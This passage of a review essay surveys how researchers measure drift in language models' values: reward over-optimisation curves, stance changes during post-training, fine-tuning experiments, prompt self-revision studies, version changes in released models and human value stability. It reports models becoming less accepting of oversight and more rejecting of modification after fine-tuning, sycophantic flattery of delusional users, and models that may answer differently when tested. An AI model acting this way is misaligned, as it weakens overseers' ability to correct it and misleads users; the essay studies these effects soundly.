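- Best-of-n: d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. In terms of KL divergence, the peak is a quarter of the way to the point where all the gains are lost. For reinforcement learning, the peak is about 14% of the way to that point. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

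The peak is a reasonable cut-off, because beyond it the model gets worse by the standard that matters. But finding it requires the gold scores, which a developer who relies on a proxy doesn't have. The peak also shifts with the proxy's quality and the training method. Reinforcement learning produced much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. They add that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while producing little KL divergence.

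In these experiments, the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the score level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would have done, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also implicitly penalises moving away from a recent version of the model, so its reference moves during training. This slowed the drift from the original model and, for reasons they didn't know, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty with its fixed reference.

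The same rise and fall appears in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score, and the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiments as its closest precedent, and notes that those experiments produced no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

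### What stands in for KL divergence

A developer can estimate KL(π ‖ π₀) by sampling responses from π and comparing the probabilities the two models give them. Computing the exact value would require summing over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10¹²⁸⁰ possible responses of 256 tokens.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, face this problem when measuring how far models' written reasoning has drifted from human language. They define drift as the average of KL(human language ‖ π) over prompts, but nobody knows the true distribution of human language, so they approximate it with three small chat models. They consider the full divergence between two language models intractable even then, so they measure how legible the reasoning is instead. The chat models read the first part of a model's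 reasoning, without the question, and guess the model's answer. A guess counts if it matches that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

Sullivan and Koller compared two ways of training three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems: supervised training on worked solutions, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than supervised training, even between versions with similar accuracy. Qwen's reasoning was about equally legible either way. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller therefore think drift occurs mainly when a model has to discover new ways of solving a task.

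Sullivan and Koller also prove that loosening any limit on the drift would allow a higher expected reward. The theorem doesn't establish how much reward is lost under a limit, so it is not by itself a strong argument against distance limits. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people get it right 90% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.14 from them, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a divergence of 1.06. A limit of 0.14 would therefore reduce accuracy by about one percentage point in this example. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the loss probably varies between tasks, and they haven't yet tested the theorem in experiments.

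Legibility is an even less direct measure of values than KL divergence. A model could develop a private shorthand for its arithmetic without changing its preferences, or explain in clear English why its preferences have changed.

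## Experiments that measure value change in language models

To find out whether a language model's values have changed, several researchers have asked it the same questions before and after a change and compared the answers. Developers can't learn this from a limit on the model's outputs during training, such as the KL penalty. Here a model's "values" are the tendencies in what it says or chooses, so researchers don't have to settle whether it really wants anything.

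### Stances on contested questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They selected 550 contested questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. A second classifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

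The model's value on a topic, v, is the average probability of each stance. Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages between an earlier saved copy of the model, t, and a later one, t′:

M(stance) = v at t′ − v at t

Drift time is the share of training steps it takes for the average to come close to its highest or lowest point.

Suppose a model's answers on immigration are 40% supportive, 50% neutral and 10% opposed, and training changes this to 65%, 30% and 5%. The drift magnitudes are +0.25, −0.20 and −0.05. They always sum to zero because the three shares total 100%. Unlike distances, they have signs, so each stance's drift magnitudes over several stages of training add up to its overall change, and a change that later reverses cancels out.

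The first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Bhatia and colleagues compared two popular sets of examples, neither designed to teach political views. WildChat consists of real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca consists of instructions and responses written by a language model. After training on WildChat, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave neutral answers on immigration much more often (+0.38). After training on Alpaca, it became more supportive (+0.15), and its neutral answers hardly changed (+0.01). The examples had the same slant, with about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive.

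The drift time for the WildChat result was 0.09. That run took about 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 500 steps, so the model had already shifted by about the first copy they could test.

It is less clear that the model came to value neutrality. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals to take a position. A model trained on them may have learned to decline political questions, and the measure can't distinguish that from having balanced views. Averaging over 50 questions also hides changes within a topic. If a model supported admitting refugees and opposed work visas, and then reversed both positions, its measured drift on immigration could be zero.

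### The same data with different training methods

The second stage of post-training usually teaches the model to prefer one of two responses to each prompt. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods for this stage. PPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, includes a KL penalty. DPO learns directly from the pairs of responses but also compares the model with its earlier version. SimPO does not make this comparison, and largely stops adjusting the model once it favours the preferred response by a set margin.

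The paper concludes that this stage causes "minimal to no" drift on two standard datasets. That seems too strong. On one of the datasets, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 that the paper cites as an effect of Alpaca. The paper sets no threshold for what counts as minimal.

They suspected that the drift was small because the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets express much the same values and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supportive responses and others to prefer the opposed ones. The table gives the change in the preferred stance for the Llama model that had learned from WildChat.

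| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

The same data moved the model a long way or hardly at all, depending on the method, so a developer can't predict the drift from the data alone. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only part of the way towards a stance it rarely took before. The immigration results fit this claim, but the abortion results don't, because opposition there rose by 0.90 from at most 0.10.

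PPO's stability may also depend on the starting model. For models trained on Alpaca, the paper reports that PPO increased opposition to immigration by 0.37. But the paper reports exactly the same drift magnitudes on all 11 topics for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be wrong.

### Known doses of harmful advice

Nobody knows how much drift these training runs should have produced, so we can't check whether the measurement is correct. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* comes closer to such a check by deliberately causing drift in controlled amounts. The paper measures drift as the change in how often a model gives the aligned answer.

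Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources or access it doesn't need for its task. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. A further 35 prompts are plainly harmful requests, which the model should refuse. A separate model labels the replies, and a hedged answer counts as not aligned.

Kaplan produced the drift by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The control learned only from correct answers to the same questions. The training was otherwise the same, so a difference between these models and the control should come from the harmful answers.

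Kaplan first tested how much the measurements vary when the model has not changed. Each model answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The table shows the self-interest results for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. The last column is a reading of Qwen's internal state.

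| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen, internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

When a drift isn't clearly different from zero, Kaplan reports how large it could still be. This equivalence bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen with 75% harmful data and reasoning on, the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. With 25% harmful data and reasoning off, the drift of −4.7 isn't clearly different from zero either, but the interval reaches −9.2, so it would be a mistake to call that model unchanged.

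Kaplan compares these bounds with a range of plus or minus 5 points, which he treated as "no effect" when planning the experiments. He says he did not commit to this range before measuring, and he does not argue that a drift of 4 points would be harmless.

The choice of control also affects what counts as drift. With reasoning off, fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points compared with the unmodified model. Llama's rate fell by 19 points. Using the model trained on correct advice as the control leaves out these changes. That control is right for isolating the effect of the harmful advice, but the distance a model has moved from its starting values should be measured against the unmodified model as a fixed reference.

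### Reasoning on and off

In the row for 75% harmful data, the same model weights are almost indistinguishable from the control with reasoning on but have drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. A developer with a threshold between 2 and 30 points would approve or reject the model depending on this setting, which users often change to save time and money.

Even brief reasoning reduced drift. In a separate run on the same model, drift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though most of that reasoning was unfinished. The aligned answers didn't seem to conceal misaligned reasoning, as the model reached a misaligned position in its reasoning and then gave an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases.

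Kaplan suggests three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The medical examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers when it doesn't reason.
- Reasoning may give the model's original safety training a chance to reassert itself.
- Reasoning makes every version more aligned, including the control, so there is less room at the top of the scale for differences to show. This can't account for most of a gap of 30 points.

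Replacing the model's reasoning with 256 tokens of dots also seemed to reduce drift, from 23 points to 15, although Kaplan considers this result uncertain. If it holds up, part of the improvement does not come from deliberation. That would complicate the view that the model has bad first reactions but good considered judgements, and that only the considered judgements are its preferences. Theories of extrapolation treat people in much this way.

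It also has the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because more than one explanation fits the two sets of answers in the table. The fine-tuning may have changed the model's preferences, with reasoning suppressing the effect, or it may have left the preferences unchanged and altered only how the model acts when it answers without reasoning. The practical risk is the same either way for a company that runs the model with reasoning off.

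### Readings from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure changes in its internal state instead of relying on its answers. The internal state is a long list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and we can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method Kaplan used compares responses that show a trait, such as power-seeking, with responses that don't, to find the direction in this space that separates the two groups. It then measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along that direction.

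The last column of the table shows this measurement for power-seeking, as a percentage of the total shift from the control to the model trained only on harmful advice. The model trained on 75% harmful data had moved 71% of the way, and its behaviour with reasoning off had also drifted by 71% of the full amount. Kaplan took the internal readings before the model reasoned, so they are probably a better guide to how it behaves with reasoning off than to what it would say after thinking.

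The readings also respond to harmless changes. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making its answers on self-interest any less aligned. Any threshold low enough to catch a shift as small as the one from the harmful content would also have flagged the harmless fine-tuning. A direction is named after the examples used to find it, but it may also reflect other features of those examples, such as their style.

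The readings also vary between training runs. Two models trained on the same harmful data from different random starting points differed by 16% of the full shift on power-seeking and by about 20% on some other traits. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would greatly overstate the method's precision.

### One score or several

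Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test covering seven dimensions, including honesty, sycophancy and self-interest. The model trained only on harmful advice showed no clear change in overall score. It scored 2.6 points lower than the unmodified model, with a confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second result was borderline.

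Averaging across dimensions can hide large changes in a few of them. If two of seven equally weighted dimensions fall by 18 and 16 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by only 4.9 points. With noise of several points, a drop that size is easy to miss.

Kaplan chose these two dimensions because they had moved most. Choosing them this way tends to exaggerate an effect, so he wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points. The oversight score moved only slightly when reasoning was on, but clearly when it was off.

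A signed average also hides changes in opposite directions, because a fall of 10 points in honesty and a rise of 10 in helpfulness cancel out. Averaging the sizes of the changes avoids this, but then noise doesn't cancel out either. If every dimension were as noisy as self-interest, an unchanged model would typically score about 3 points instead of 0.

Another option is to raise an alarm if any one dimension moves clearly. With seven independent dimensions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

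1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

Each dimension needs a false alarm rate of about 0.7% to bring the overall rate back down to about 5%. The smallest drift the test can reliably detect in each dimension then rises by about a quarter, for example from 3.2 points to 4.0. This loss of sensitivity seems acceptable when the concern is a large change in one dimension. The test still leaves out any dimension that nobody thought to include, and someone has to decide whether 5 points of sycophancy matter as much as 5 points of dishonesty.

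### Differences between texts

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a single number for monitoring models that improve themselves over many cycles. Their Goal Drift Index compares the model's response to a task at some later cycle with its first response to the same task. It adds up four kinds of difference, each with its own weight:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution

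A language model converts each response into a vector, and the difference in meaning between two responses is (1 − cosine similarity)/2, calculated from their vectors. The vocabulary measure compares how often each word appears, and the format measure compares features such as length and the number of lines. The distribution measure compares a collection of recent responses with the original ones.

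None of the four components of the index measures a difference in goals. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job, and the model's answer changes from "Yes, take it" to "No, turn it down" in otherwise similar words. If the cosine similarity is 0.9, the difference in meaning is 0.05, which adds 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.019 to the index. If the model keeps its advice but presents it as a long list, and the average difference in format is 0.8, that adds 0.168, almost nine times as much. Even two answers on unrelated subjects, with a similarity of 0, differ in meaning by only 0.5, which adds 0.19.

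The model may not change at all. The paper treats each cycle as producing a new model, but its procedure is to show the model feedback on its last response and ask for a better one. It mentions no training step. If the weights stay the same, a fresh conversation would return the model to its starting point, and the index measures how much the model has edited an answer.

In the experiments, Qwen3-8B worked on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. Its scores rose by about 18% in programming, 17% in mathematics and 4% in truthfulness. The index can't separate these improvements from unwanted drift, because improving an answer also requires changing the text.

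Sahoo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.44 for their drift index and report means of 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness. They take this as evidence that drift stayed under control, but many individual tasks can exceed the threshold even when the mean is below it. The standard deviation for programming was 0.12, so a task one standard deviation above the mean would be exactly at the threshold. The procedure is also supposed to stop when the index passes 0.44, which would help keep the means below that value.

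The framework separately checks for rule violations, such as making up facts. This check found 170 violations in the truthfulness tasks and none in mathematics, even though the mean index was almost the same for both. The direct check seems to have been far more informative than the distance.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many tasks converged, meaning that their quality stopped changing. In one place it reports 27.5% but gives the count as 173 out of 189, which is 91.5%. Elsewhere it gives 91.5% and 91.0%, while a figure caption says that 72.5% did not converge. It also counts 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 for each task, although tasks were supposed to stop once they converged. We therefore can't tell how often the stopping rules had any effect.

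### Thresholds from noise and from labels

Sahoo and colleagues derived their threshold from labelled examples. People marked each response in a small set as showing substantial drift or not, and the threshold is the value of the index that best reproduces their labels. "Best" here means the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 10 responses have drifted, and a threshold catches 8 of them with 2 false alarms, F1 is 16/20, or 0.8. F1 weights false alarms and misses equally. A developer who worries more about missing a dangerous change would want a lower threshold, even with the same labels.

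The set of examples was very small. The paper gives its size as 6 tasks in one place and 18 in another, and even 18 tasks over three cycles make only 54 responses, many of them versions of each other. It also says that each type of task gets its own threshold, but it reports 0.44 for all three. More seriously, it doesn't explain how the people who labelled the examples decided what counted as substantial drift. Their decisions could depend on how much change they considered acceptable, and the threshold can't be better justified than their labels.

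Kaplan instead derives a cut-off from noise, called the minimum detectable drift. It is the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. For Qwen with reasoning on, it was about 3 points on self-interest. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, because their answers varied more.

The minimum detectable drift is a good threshold for deciding whether a model has changed, but a poor one for deciding whether the change is acceptable. With four times as many questions, it would fall from 3.2 points to 1.6. If we treated every detectable drift as unacceptable, a drift of 2 points would become unacceptable only because the test had more questions. Similarly, a model whose answers vary a lot would be allowed to drift further than a consistent one.

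A threshold based on labels can at least reflect what people consider harmful, but it needs many more examples and a clear standard for labelling them. It could also use Kaplan's noise measurements, since a limit of 3 points is of little use when the test can reliably detect only changes of 8 points or more.

### Utility functions fitted to choices

The tests so far score answers against categories chosen by the researchers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead tried to infer a model's own ranking from its choices. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

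They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns a gap into a probability, so a gap of 0 gives 50% and a large gap gives nearly 100%. Larger models had more consistent preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

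We could fit these functions before and after retraining and measure the change using the distances between rankings and between utilities from earlier sections. The averages have no natural unit, so we would have to normalise them or compare the choice probabilities instead. One possible distance is the average change in P over all 124,750 pairs.

Even that distance mixes changes in what the model prefers with changes in how consistently it chooses. Suppose x is 1 unit better than y and both variances are 1, so the model chooses x 76% of the time. If both standard deviations double, it chooses x only 64% of the time. The probability has fallen by 12 points, but the model's ranking is the same and only its consistency has changed. The fitted utilities also treat consistency as strength of preference, though a model may choose one sandwich over another every time without caring much about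 sandwiches.

Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a model's utilities to match those of a citizen assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias. This is a kind of before-and-after comparison, but the aim was not to preserve the model's earlier values. Measuring drift would require using the earlier fitted utilities as the reference.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuned models more directly with their base models, using hypothetical choices about being modified, replaced or copied. The fine-tuning data consisted of dialogues in which the models describe what they are. Some fine-tuned models rejected modification and approved of copying themselves more often than their base models did, even when the description contained no preferences or goals. Someone checking the training data for stated values might therefore have found nothing concerning.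 The models only answered questions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would resist modification in practice.

All of these tests could miss a model that recognises it is being tested and answers differently.

### Models that revise themselves

In the training experiments, someone else changed the model, whereas extrapolation is closer to a model reflecting on its own values and revising them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models released in 2024 and 2025 the tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted the draft or declared itself finished.

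Each model did this nine times. It had no goal in three runs, was told to make itself happier in three, and was told to make itself better by whatever standard it chose in three. The two Claude models stopped by themselves in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped by itself in only one. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101, and GPT-4o was still adding material at the end.

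Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the revisions, including the run of 101 revisions. This is some evidence against the worry that repeated self-revision must lead to strange values, as it did for the seven Armstrongs. But the evidence is about the words in a prompt, which may not show how much weight each value has. For part of the analysis, Stroganov searched for groups of related words, and this method would find "honesty" whether a prompt ranked it first or last. The wording around these values also kept changing.

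The Jaccard index compares two sets of values by dividing the number of values in both sets by the number in either. Stroganov uses it to compare the final prompts of different runs, but it could also compare the first and last prompts of one run. If the first prompt lists honesty, helpfulness and safety and the last lists honesty, helpfulness and curiosity, the index is 2/4, which gives a distance of 0.5. The index doesn't measure how much the new value differs from the old one, so the distance would be the same if the model had replaced safety with ruthlessness.

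The study also tested whether the changes a model made when trying to improve itself were real improvements. The model answered the same question under an old prompt and under the next one, and a judge chose the better answer without knowing which was which. The judge was the same model, either following the old prompt or with no prompt. The first judge is like each Armstrong approving his successor, and the second is like keeping Armstrong 1 to approve every step. For all five models tested this way, the two judges agreed on whether the changes were for the better. But each comparison covered only one step, so small changes could still have added up unnoticed.

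Stroganov could restore the original judge by deleting the prompt, because the weights never changed. That makes the experiment much safer than the cases philosophers worry about, but also less like them. A model that trained itself on its own conclusions might lose the judgement it started with, and a study of prompts can't rule that out.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents with different assigned values repeatedly improved their own work on a programming benchmark. Agents told to value openness did best and those told to value conservation did worst. When the agents could also revise their values in every round, the gap between the best and worst scores was about a third as large. This doesn't show that their values converged under reflection, because two agents can score equally well while valuing quite different things. To find out whether they did,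 someone would have to measure the distance between the agents' values at the start and at the end.

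## Observed change in released models and in people

Researchers who fine-tune a model know what they changed. Companies often change their released language models without explaining how, and people's values change without anyone planning it. In both cases, an outsider can only ask the same questions at two different times and compare the answers.

### Two versions of ChatGPT

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One of their tests used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. They measured drift partly by "mismatch", the share of questions that two versions answered differently.

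GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the poll questions changed between its March and June versions. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so noise can't explain most of the change. Mismatch, the share of questions whose answers differ, is a metric on sets of answers, but it treats every change alike, so moving from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as moving to "strongly disagree".

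GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion questions in March but only 22.1% in June. For example, its March response to one question was that the United States would become less important in the world, while its June response was that it had no personal opinions. At least three quarters of the questions therefore have no June opinion to compare with the March one. The results show that GPT-4 gave opinions less often, but not whether, or how much, the opinions themselves changed.

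The way a test scores answers can reverse the direction of the change it measures. On programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had started adding formatting marks that stopped its code from running. After the researchers removed the extra text, the share rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. A test of values could go wrong in the same way if a model gave the same moral advice in a format that the grader didn't recognise.

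An average can also understate how many individual answers changed. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, with some mistakes corrected and new ones made.

### One name, two months apart

The versions from March and June 2023 had separate labels, but a company can also change a model without changing its name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people who may be losing touch with reality. Another language model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Each conversation began with one of 14 messages on topics such as hidden signs in everyday noise. Graders scored each reply for good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

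Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through its API in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August test that used the same 14 opening messages and the same model name. When another version of GPT-5 graded the conversations, bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, and good outweighed bad by a similar order of magnitude in October. Human graders scored only the October conversations and gave 5.05 for good behaviour and 1.95 for bad, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. The reversal may therefore be smaller than the automated scores suggest.

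GPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, which makes it less likely that the simulated user or the grader caused the reversal. It more likely happened because OpenAI replaced the model. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses.

Two tests can miss a change that is reversed between them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a week because it had made the model too sycophantic. Someone who tested the model in March and again in May could have found no drift.

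Scores also depend on how the model is accessed. In the October tests, GPT-4o scored 12.70 for bad behaviour through the API but 7.40 in the chat interface. A researcher who used the API one month and the chat interface the next would have recorded a large change even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

### Names with dates

Some model names include a date, and developers use them to keep getting the same version. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested one of these names by asking GPT-4.1 whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The model judged each of 216 founder profiles 25 times. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, gender and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and repeated it a year later with identical prompts.

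The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Comparing only rankings would have shown no drift, because the model preferred the same founders both times.

The size of the change also depends on the scale. Facchini measures the premium as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If elite founders get €10,000 more on average and the standard deviation is €20,000, d is 0.5. If the model's decisions then become more variable and the standard deviation rises to €25,000, d falls to 0.4, even though elite founders still get €10,000 more.

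Facchini distinguishes version drift, where a company changes how it delivers a model, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind a name. The change in GPT-4.1 looks like version drift, but Facchini doesn't claim to have identified the cause. In 2025 the test program recorded the model it requested but not the one the company reported using.

Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route in 2026. If the original model is gone, researchers can't ask it new questions, so they can measure change only against the answers already recorded.

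Other researchers have reported faster changes in behaviour under the same dated model name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator for agents that adapt to its judgements. A measure of the coupling between the evaluator and the agents averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June. According to the paper, an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is too large to be random variation between runs, but sixteen runs can't rule out other causes, such as a software fault that produces exactly 0 every time.

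*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one fixed model version in June and August and found that one component of its bias in moral judgements had halved while another hadn't changed. The model had also begun refusing two questions about veterinary cases. In June it reasoned before answering 59% of the time, but the settings the researchers used to recover its earlier behaviour made it reason every time. This difference matters because the same weights can give very different answers with reasoning on and off, as Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reported.

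An outsider who sees a model's answers change therefore can't tell which of these happened:

- The company changed the weights, by further training or by switching to another model.
- It changed the hidden instructions or the safety filters.
- It changed how it runs the model, for example by storing the weights less precisely or making the model reason less.
- The answers varied by chance, or the grader changed.

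Running each version twice at the same time, as Chen and colleagues did, gives an estimate of chance variation but doesn't help with the other causes. Which cause is responsible makes little difference to a user who gets bad advice, but it matters if we want to know whether the model's own tendencies have moved. A company can undo a change of instructions by restoring the old ones, but it needs a saved copy of the old weights to undo a change of weights.

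### From one generation to the next

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid much of this problem because researchers can keep the old version and run it on the same software as the new one. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three successive generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. They used five benchmarks of trustworthiness with three prompt templates, and the conference version reports 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual answers.

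Fan and colleagues measured drift by averaging the absolute differences between neighbouring generations, so noise alone would give an unchanged model a positive score. Each evaluation covered about 200 questions. If a model that gives good answers 70% of the time were tested on two different random sets of 200 questions, its scores would typically differ by 3.7 points. Fan and colleagues therefore compared the drift with the level expected from noise alone, and found it was well above that.

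Because the reference point moves, a model whose score changes by 10 points twice could end up 20 points from its starting score or back where it started.

Some studies focus on particular values. *Evaluating biases in large language models over time* compares 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and finds that the newer models appear less left-leaning. According to Kaplan's review of earlier work, M. Z. Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models.

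Companies usually intend a new generation of a model to differ from the previous one, so a large distance between the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 is not evidence that training went wrong. Users who relied on the old model's judgement may still want to know about the change.

### How much people's values change

Psychologists have measured people's values over much longer periods. Many use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, achievement, power and benevolence. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values close together. People rate on a questionnaire how much they resemble someone who holds each value.

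Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave this questionnaire three times, four years apart, to 270 people who were aged 20 to 28 at the start. They report several kinds of stability, which are easy to confuse.

Mean change shows whether a value became more or less important to the group on average. Power, self-transcendence (concern for others) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition) became more important, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed about the same.

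Rank-order stability shows whether the people who cared most about a value at the start still cared most about it later. It is a correlation across people, calculated separately for each value. Vecchione and colleagues found an average of 0.69 between the first two waves and 0.77 between the second and third. These are high correlations, but they don't show that individuals kept their priorities. Suppose three people rate two values from 1 to 6:

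| Person | Achievement, first and later | Power, first and later |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, then 3 | 4, then 6 |
| Ben | 4, then 2 | 3, then 5 |
| Carla | 3, then 1 | 2, then 4 |

Of the three people, Ana still cares the most about achievement and Carla the least. The same is true of power, so the rank-order stability of both values is 1. But all three started out caring more about achievement than power, and now care more about power.

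Individuals can also move a long way when the group average stays the same. If the spread of scores doesn't change either, the standard deviation of individual changes is

SD of change = SD of scores × √(2(1 − r))

With a correlation r of 0.69, the standard deviation of the changes is 0.79 of the original standard deviation. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about one person in five moves by more than one original standard deviation.

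Some of that movement could be noise. If people's scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.8 even when their values hadn't changed, noise alone would give a figure of 0.63. To separate noise from real change, researchers could give people the questionnaire twice within a few weeks, much as Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice.

The third kind of stability is closest to a preference distance, because it compares a person's own ordering of the ten values at two times. For 75% of respondents, the two orderings correlated above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.45 means that about 16 of the 45 pairs of values switched order, compared with 22 or 23 for two unrelated orderings.

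These figures compare each wave with the one before it, so they also use a moving reference. If people's final scores depended on their first scores only through the middle ones, the rank-order correlation over all eight years would be about 0.69 × 0.77, or 0.53. It would be higher if some people drifted away from their original values and then returned.

Vecchione and colleagues also found that changes in different values were correlated in a pattern that mirrors Schwartz's circle. Someone who comes to care more about security will probably care more about conformity too, and less about excitement. A distance that adds up the changes in all ten values may therefore count one underlying change several times.

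Younger people's values move in different directions. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 382 pupils for two years from age 10 and found that self-enhancement and openness to change became more important to them. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues followed 465 students from age 15 to 18 and found that both power over other people and concern for nature became more important to them on average.

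### Which changes make someone a different person

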